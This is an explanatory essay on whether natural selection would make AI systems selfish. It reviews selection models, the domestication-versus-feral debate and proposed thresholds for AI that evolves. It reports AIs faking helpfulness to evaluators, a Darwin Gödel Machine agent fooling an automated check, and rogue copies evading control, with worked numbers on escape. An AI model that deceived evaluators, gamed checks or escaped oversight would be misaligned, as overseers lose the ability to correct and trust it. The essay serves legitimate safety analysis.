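| 100% | 10% | 40.5% |
| 90% | 10% | 26% |
| 74% or less | 0 | 0% |
| 100% | 53% or more | 0% |

People can also reward helpful AIs in normal times, for instance with more computing power. If the reward is a fraction *B* of an instance's normal output, selection favours full alignment when *rB* ≥ *c*. Lo and Zhao compare this to Hamilton's rule, with *r* measuring how reliably people direct rewards to AIs that help. If *s* is 90%, *r* is 0.8, so a reward of at least 12.5% of normal output covers a cost of 10%. Benefits that reach every AI alike do not make selection favour alignment. If an AI makes people richer, they may buy more computers, but its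 selfish rivals can use those computers too.

This is a form of reciprocity, which Hendrycks expected to fail once AIs no longer needed people. Lo and Zhao largely agree, but their model shows how it could fail earlier. A lineage might put resources into its own recovery instead of helping. A growing AI population might need more restoration than a fixed human capacity can provide. People might also leave the work of evaluating AIs to others, since everyone benefits from it but only those who do it bear the burden.

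The results also depend on whether instances act independently. If all copies of a model took the same action in each generation, the lineage could not hedge by having only some copies help. Lo and Zhao find that selection would favour either full alignment or none. With the numbers above and perfect human accuracy, full alignment lasts only while *h* is below about 16%, whereas independent instances retain some alignment up to about 53%.

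Even if selection favours some helpfulness, it may not be enough for people. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned instances raise human population growth and self-directed ones lower it, and that these effects increase as AIs become more numerous relative to people. If there is no limit to this influence, the share of helpful instances that people need is

harm / (benefit + harm)

If an aligned instance does twice as much good as a self-directed one does harm, this share is one third. If AIs could also outgrow people without human help, 40.5% in the table above would be enough for both populations to grow. At 26%, selection would still favour some helpfulness, but the human population would eventually decline to zero.

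AIs that depend entirely on people for recovery cannot cause this outcome in the model. As the human population shrinks, people restore fewer AIs, so failures reduce the AI population and its influence. The outcome can also depend on chance. In one set of 1,000 simulations, AIs had some capacity of their own, and the runs started from the same state and differed only in when failures occurred. Helpfulness reached the required level within ten human generations in 52% of them.

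Lo and Zhao also examine penalties for selfish AIs. In their example, helping reduces an AI's copies by 10%, faking helpfulness by 15%, and escaping human control by 20%, and evaluators make mistakes 10% of the time. Real compliance wins only if the penalty removes between about 12% and 56% of an AI's copies. A weaker penalty leaves selfish AIs with more copies, while a stronger one favours faking because evaluators sometimes penalise honest AIs by mistake.

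Helpfulness established by penalties may not last after the penalties end. If helpful AIs reproduce 5% less than selfish ones each generation and people no longer distinguish between them, the ratio of helpful to selfish AIs falls to about 8% of its starting value after 50 normal generations. In other simulations, a population typically took between 600 and 2,200 AI generations to approach the mix that selection favoured, so its behaviour soon after controls end could be a misleading guide to its later behaviour.

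When Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 sets of parameters from ranges they considered illustrative, only 2.4% produced enough alignment for people. Adding a reward of 20% in normal times raised this to 36.4%. Lo and Zhao stress that these figures are not probabilities, because nobody has measured most of the parameters. Another weakness is that they treat people's willingness to evaluate AIs as an inherited trait that changes over human generations, whereas governments can require and fund such evaluation within a few years.

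### Which premises depend on who controls copying

Hendrycks's claims that AI systems can evolve by natural selection and that competition is a strong force on them still hold despite these objections, but his history of AI does not show that competition overrides human choices. Competition favours whatever customers, companies and regulators reward, as long as they decide which models to copy.

The claim that selection produces selfish behaviour holds for replicators in Dawkins's sense. It holds for behaviour towards people only if ignoring or harming them gets an AI copied more than helping them does. When people control copying, this depends mainly on how well they can tell real help from apparent help. Harris's deceptive AIs succeed because evaluators cannot tell the two apart.

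If AIs could obtain computers and recover from failures without human help, their success would depend much less on human approval. Hendrycks's conclusion would then be considerably more plausible, although selection would favour harming people only where those people competed with AIs for resources or got in their way.

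## Who controls reproduction: breeding and uncontrolled evolution

Lewontin's conditions hold for both wolves and poodles. Wolves breed without human help, whereas people decide which poodles have puppies, and the two animals have turned out very differently. In *The Selfish Machine*, which is mainly a reply to Hendrycks, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argue that whether selection makes AI systems selfish will similarly depend on whether people control how the systems reproduce.

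### Darwinian spaces

Boudry and Friederich take their framework from Godfrey-Smith's book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009). Many populations meet Lewontin's conditions but only loosely resemble Darwin's examples, so Godfrey-Smith rates populations on several scales, which together form a Darwinian space. The clearest cases of natural selection lie in one corner, and marginal cases lie further away.

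| Scale | Clearest Darwinian cases | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of inheritance | High, with occasional mutations | Perfect for copied files, lower for distilled models |
| Effect of small changes | Usually small, so populations can improve gradually | Usually small for weights, often fatal for code |
| Cause of success | The individual's own traits | Partly traits, partly price and the maker's reputation |
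| Reproductive specialisation | Separate germ cells and body cells | A master file and server copies, though any copy could start a new line |
| Route of inheritance | From parents only | Also from rivals, through published methods and shared code |
| Direction by intelligent agents | None | People, and increasingly AI systems, plan the variants and choose among them |

Empires are another marginal case, because they can grow at their neighbours' expense without ever having offspring.

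Boudry and Friederich consider the last scale the most important. Intelligent agents can direct variation, as aircraft engineers do when they use physics to predict which designs will fly, and they can also direct selection. Boudry and Friederich think directing selection has more effect, because a breeder who chooses among random mutants still ends up with what they like.

A population can be only marginally Darwinian and still be dangerous. AIs that redesigned themselves with great foresight would be an example, and Boudry and Friederich take such scenarios seriously. They argue only against the claim that selection by itself will make AIs selfish.

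### Domestication and ferality

Biologists usually call animals domesticated if people control their reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, because most of them choose their own mates. Animals go feral when they escape human control and breed on their own again. Boudry and Friederich regard today's AI systems as domesticated. GPT-5 exists because OpenAI decided to build it, not because GPT-4 competed with other models in the wild and left slightly altered copies of itself.

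Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because Lewontin's conditions cover both. Boudry and Friederich agree that the conditions cover both, but object that he bases his expectation of selfishness on wild animals. Breeders killed many of the dogs that attacked people, or kept them from breeding, which produced meek and obedient breeds. But domestication does not ensure safety. Breeders have also produced fighting dogs, and an army that selected AI weapons for lethality would be domesticating them in the same sense.

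Companies in a competitive market might still breed something that none of them wants. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation, where competition made flying safer because passengers and regulators demanded safety. Legal settlements helped bankrupt Pan Am after the 1988 bombing of one of its flights over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures. But a plane crash is public and investigators can usually trace its cause, whereas an AI that gives subtly bad advice to millions of people may never cause an event that anyone investigates.

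Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AIs that copied themselves and competed without supervision could gravely endanger people. They doubt that blind selection would shape such AIs for long, since a highly intelligent AI would presumably plan its own successors. But selection would continue even then, because a lineage that plans its successors can't control how fast its rivals spread. Lineages that plan for rapid copying could still displace those that plan for something else. In Harris's model, AIs design all their successors, yet selection still determines which lineages grow.

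### Evolvable AI

*Evolvable AI*, a more alarming paper published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026, warns that current trends may soon produce AI systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution. Viktor Müller, who studies the evolution of viruses, wrote it with the AI researcher Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, the biologist whose classification of replicators Godfrey-Smith discussed.

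Evolvable AI must meet the same conditions as any evolving population. Müller and colleagues are most concerned about the point at which its evolution could keep producing more complex systems. They think reaching that point may matter more than reaching human-level intelligence. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* reports that they see two thresholds still to cross, because people still maintain AI systems and deployment policies still limit open-ended evolution.

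Müller and colleagues distinguish two settings. In the breeder setting, people set the criteria of success and control reproduction. Examples include Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt, which evolve prompts, and AutoML-Zero, which evolved short programs from basic mathematical operations and rediscovered central ideas of machine learning. In the ecosystem setting, AI systems spread according to how well they persist and copy themselves. Müller and colleagues cite Tierra, where parasites evolved, as a small example, and argue that selfish replication in such settings reliably leads to cheating and deception.

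They consider the breeder setting less likely to end in catastrophe, but think AI development is edging towards the ecosystem setting, and cite the Darwin Gödel Machine as one example. Boudry objects in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people chose the coding tests which largely determine which of the system's agents reproduce. He is right about that system, which automates breeding. It would come closer to Tierra only if the agents gained control over the tests or the copying.

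Müller and colleagues propose several safeguards:

- People would have to approve any step by which an AI deploys or hosts itself.
- Developers would record and review the origin of adapters, which are small files that modify a model's weights, and of merges, which combine the weights of several models.
- Routine tests would make deception costly.

HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* gives the strongest version of the main recommendation, which is that humans must keep central control of AI reproduction and that this control must be "absolute and complete".

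### How well the biological analogies hold

Müller and colleagues base much of their case on comparisons with living things, including livestock. They argue that farmers kept control of cattle because traits such as milk yield do not help a cow escape, whereas AI developers select for intelligence, which might help an AI do so. Boudry replies that chess computers far surpass the best human players and are as easy to control as ever. But a chess program can only output moves, while an agent with a command line could use greater ability to get around its restrictions.

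The comparison with cattle also leaves out that breeders selected for tameness, much as AI companies train and select models for obedience. Whether people keep control therefore depends on how well developers can measure obedience in increasingly capable models, and cattle breeding doesn't show how well they can do this.

The rabies virus has no intelligence, yet it alters the behaviour of infected mammals in ways that help it spread. This supports the claim that an AI could manipulate people without being cleverer than they are. But the virus evolved this ability because strains that had it infected more animals. A language model may learn to flatter people from human writing, without any competition between variants. The analogy shows what uncontrolled evolution can produce, but it is not evidence that AI systems are evolving in the same way now.

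Müller and colleagues argue that control must be perfect, because otherwise it will select for AIs that can evade it, just as pesticides and antibiotics select for resistant pests and bacteria. This is a real danger if copies inherit differences in how well they evade control, but an example with invented numbers shows that imperfect control can still work.

Suppose there are 1,000 rogue copies of an agent. Each makes two more copies and then stops, and defenders catch 60% of the new ones before they can reproduce. Each generation is 80% as large as the last, so the population makes about 10,000 further copies before it dies out. If one new copy in a million has a heritable change that lets it evade the defenders, the chance that at least one appears is about 1%. If the defenders catch only 45%, each generation is 10% larger than the last, and an evasive copy will almost certainly appear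 if growth continues.

Control therefore has to be strong enough to make the population shrink, and it has to start while there are few copies. Vaccination campaigns eradicated smallpox without reaching every person on Earth. AI may be harder to contain than bacteria, though, because an agent could work out how to evade control, while bacteria depend on random mutation. If one copy in 10,000 managed this, the chance of at least one evasive copy in the example would rise from 1% to about 63%.

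Gene transfer is a closer analogy, since bacteria can pick up resistance genes from quite different bacteria. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), by the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks, explains that a language model could similarly predict what it needs to survive and then find code that provides it. Harness code suits such borrowing because one program can often use a function written for another. Weights are less portable because merging them usually requires models of the same design.

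Boudry and Friederich instead argue that this sharing mixes the lineages of AI systems, which weakens natural selection. This is true of selection among whole agents, because a useful component no longer benefits only the lineage where it arose. But the component may spread faster, as a resistance gene does among bacteria.

Müller and colleagues also mention cyanobacteria, which filled the atmosphere with oxygen and so made much of the Earth hostile to earlier life. The example shows that a replicator can do enormous harm without malice. But nothing was deliberately trying to stop the cyanobacteria, so their spread does not show that AI systems could grow on that scale.

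Boudry uses analogies of his own to explain why he expects feral AIs and their opponents to remain in an arms race. He argues that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and that decades of computer viruses have not caused a catastrophe. But a parasite that kills all its hosts dies with them, whereas an AI that could maintain itself would not need people. Any parasites that did wipe out their hosts are also no longer around to be counted. The record of computer viruses is weak evidence because, as *The Selfish Machine* itself notes, most of them do not mutate, so defenders have had little experience with programs that evolve.

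### The exchange in PNAS

Boudry condensed his case into a letter to PNAS, *Domesticated, not feral*, and a reply appeared in July. Both sides agree that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous, but disagree about how close it is and how much the world should do to prevent it.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that even breeding can go wrong. Developers will have to judge increasingly complex systems "phenotypically", by their behaviour, and tests of behaviour can miss rare but catastrophic failures. For example, a model that fails once in 100,000 uses has about a 90% chance of getting through 10,000 tests without failing. If people use it a million times a day, it will fail about ten times a day.

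In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that breeders judged dogs by their appearance and behaviour for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. This shows that breeders can select deliberately without understanding how the animal works, but it does not address rare failures. Boudry and Friederich's own paper mentions that breeders' potato varieties often turned out to be poisonous. A hidden fault in one dog endangers only the people who meet it, whereas a hidden fault in a model is present in every copy.

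The dispute over deception is partly about the meaning of the word. Müller and colleagues argue that deception gives AIs leverage over people whether it evolved or arose from training, and that AIs could use this leverage to gain the ability to replicate. Boudry thinks language models only appear to deceive, because they continue stories as their training text suggests. *Instrumental succession* likewise explains reported cases of AI self-preservation as imitation of human behaviour in that text. But imitated deception could still mislead an operator, so Müller and colleagues are right that its origin does not affect the immediate danger.

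The origin of deception matters for predicting whether it will become more common. If a model misleads evaluators or customers and its maker keeps it for that reason, deception has increased the number of its copies. An agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine has already earned a perfect score by fooling an automated check. Boudry therefore goes too far in arguing that a deployed model's future propagation doesn't depend at all on how well it deceives anyone. He is more convincing when he says that companies retrain models they catch deceiving people, which selects against deception they can detect.

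Müller and colleagues cite the self-copying tests by Pan and colleagues and by Palisade Research as evidence that the danger is near. They describe the Palisade agents as having copied themselves without authorisation, but those agents were following instructions. The tests show that agents are acquiring an ability they would need in an ecosystem setting, but not that they have begun to use it on their own.

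Müller and colleagues also invoke the precautionary principle of the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They conclude that the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. Boudry objects that such reasoning ignores the harm precautions can cause. He argues that opposition to nuclear power led to tens of thousands of early deaths from fossil-fuel pollution. But he accepts that a truly catastrophic and irreversible risk might justify an exception.

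The Rio wording partly meets his objection, because it covers only cost-effective measures. Banning the release of self-replicating agents would sacrifice little, and Boudry supports such a ban. Absolute central control over all AI reproduction would sacrifice far more, since it would seem to rule out publishing weights. Whether that control is justified depends on how likely and how severe the danger is, and the precautionary principle cannot establish either.

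In the original paper, Müller and colleagues asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry replied that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had undergone selection in the wild for a very long time, while AI systems have always been domesticated. Müller and colleagues answer that he misread them. They meant that people knew before the pandemic how new diseases jump from animals to humans, and could have regulated those routes more strictly. Read this way, the comparison supports early regulation but is not evidence of how far AI has evolved. Boudry doubts that anyone had mapped every route, and expects the dangerous kinds of feral AI to be just as hard to foresee.

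### Cases between the two settings

Existing and hypothetical AI systems can fall between breeding and uncontrolled evolution, so it helps to ask separately who decides which variants are copied and who could stop the copying.

| Case | Who makes the variants | Who decides which are copied | Who could stop the copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial model | Its developer | The developer, influenced by customers | The developer |
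| Open weights | The developer and thousands of users | Users | Nobody alone, once many people have copies |
| Agent that pays for its own computing | The agent | Nobody; its income sets the number of copies | Cloud companies and payment services, if they notice |
| Programs in Tierra | Random errors | Nobody | The person running the computer |

Selection in Tierra, Ray's digital ecosystem, ran without human choices, though Ray could switch the system off at any time. By contrast, no single person or company can withdraw every copy of a model with openly released weights, even though people choose to make each copy.

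A commercial model is close to the breeding end of the range, though its users act as breeders alongside its maker. OpenAI restored GPT-4o after users protested against its withdrawal, so the model's effect on its users helped keep it in service. This was still domestication because OpenAI made the decision, but it shows how a model could survive by making people attached to it, whether or not the attachment is good for them.

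Müller and colleagues think that open weights, with many users selecting for different things, look "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Platforms may select for engagement, and criminals for models that get past filters. Boudry compares this to traditional farming, in which thousands of people bred crops and dogs without a central plan. He adds that many breeders with different tastes are less likely to produce a single selfish type.

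Boudry is right that selection by many breeders is not blind. But when thousands of people breed AIs independently, one careless or malicious breeder may be enough to release a dangerous variety, and the others cannot recall it. Boudry compares AIs bred for engagement to cigarettes, which companies designed to be addictive. The comparison supports his view that the harm comes from human intentions, but it also shows how much harm deliberate selection can do.

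An agent that paid for its own computing would be much closer to uncontrolled evolution. Suppose, with invented numbers, that running one copy costs $10 a day and every copy spends all its income on the next day's computing. Honest copies earn $11 a day, so their number grows by 10% a day. Copies that also send fraudulent messages earn $12 a day, so their number grows by 20%. If both groups started at the same size, the fraudulent copies would outnumber the honest ones by about 14 to one after 30 days, even if nobody wanted fraud to spread.

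Customers would choose what to buy from such agents, but not which agents reproduce. If customers recognised the fraud and stopped paying, honest agents could reproduce more than fraudulent ones. Customers would then affect selection as pollinators affect which flowers set seed, without anybody planning the outcome.

### Measurable thresholds

The distinction between breeder and ecosystem settings is hard to enforce unless regulators can tell when a system is moving from one to the other. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that developers assess five properties:

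- whether the system can copy itself or start new instances;
- whether prompts, memories, tools, code or other changes persist in later versions;
- whether it can produce variants, for instance by rewriting or fine-tuning itself;
- whether rewards, popularity, profits or evasion select among the variants;
- whether it can act on its surroundings through browsers, command lines, cloud services or robots.

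They point to Continual Harness, a system in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory while it runs. They also want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records that list the ancestors of each prompt, memory, adapter and merged model. These records would help investigators find every descendant of a faulty version and help researchers see whether harmful variants had left more copies than harmless ones.

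The thresholds are mostly prohibitions and required safeguards. Agents may not acquire cloud computing on their own or deploy themselves without supervision. Developers must be able to revoke each variant and run shutdown tests they have specified in advance. These rules would catch the self-funding agent early. They would be less effective for models with open weights, because revoking a variant works only on computers that check whether it is still authorised.

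Rana and Singh do not say how to weigh the five properties when making a decision. Simply counting them could flag harmless systems, because many ordinary coding agents already keep notes, modify code and use a command line. The ability to reproduce without human approval deserves the most weight. A lineage grows when each copy produces, on average, more than one new working copy, so a useful test would estimate how close a system comes to that threshold against realistic defences.

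### Humans and AI as one unit of selection

Müller and colleagues suggest that evolvable AI could become a major evolutionary transition, a rare event that changes what is inherited or which units evolve. Brooks is not convinced that this has begun. He notes that AI systems are growing more complex and starting to work in teams, but that similar changes happen in ordinary evolution. But he thinks a lasting symbiosis of humans and machines would definitely count as one.

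Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, argue that growing interdependence could join humans and AI into a single unit that selection acts on as a whole. The usual precedent is the mitochondrion, the part of a cell that supplies most of its energy. Its ancestors were free-living bacteria, but mitochondria now reproduce only inside cells and are inherited with them.

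Rainey (2023) explains in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* that combinations of humans and AIs must themselves meet Lewontin's conditions to become such an individual, so depending on AI is not enough. The pairs would have to differ, some would have to leave more offspring pairs than others, and the offspring pairs would have to resemble their parents.

Rules imposed from outside can supply these conditions before the partners evolve them. Rainey describes an experiment with 60 small communities of red and green fluorescent bacteria. Every 48 hours, the researchers chose 30 communities and used two samples from each to found the next 60. When they chose at random, the faster-growing green bacteria had taken over every community after 35 rounds. When they chose the communities with the most even mix of colours, both colours survived because selection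 among communities outweighed the green bacteria's advantage within each one.

Rainey imagines a law that requires everyone to carry an AI device and parents to copy its contents to their children's devices. If the inherited AI affected how many children people had, selection would act on families and their AIs together. Over time, people and their AIs might come to depend on each other so much that the arrangement would continue without the law.

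This seems a long way off. Each bacterial community stayed in its own container, whereas a company can update millions of devices overnight. Such updates would erase most of the differences between families' AIs and let a program spread even if it reduced the number of children its users had. Evolution would also be slow, since 35 rounds took the bacteria about ten weeks but 35 human generations would take roughly a thousand years.

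In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), Rainey distinguishes three routes by which AI could affect human evolution. Large AI systems that persist without reproducing can change the conditions under which humans evolve, and he thinks today's language models broadly fit this description. Such systems do not form a joint individual with humans, because the two do not reproduce together. A joint individual could form if self-replicating AIs entered lasting partnerships with people, or if AI became something that each child inherits and needs to develop.

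A lineage that arises within another does not always become its partner. Rainey gives the example of transmissible cancers, such as the facial tumours of Tasmanian devils. These cancers began as an animal's own cells, escaped its control, and now spread between animals as an evolving population that harms its hosts.

An AI inherited through its human partner's children would gain an evolutionary advantage by helping that partner because, like an animal's genes in Dawkins's account, the two would reach the next generation by the same route. But selection would favour pairs that left more descendants, which would not necessarily improve people's lives. Rainey also warns that a government or religious group could alter what the devices pass on, and so steer the behaviour of later generations towards its own goals.
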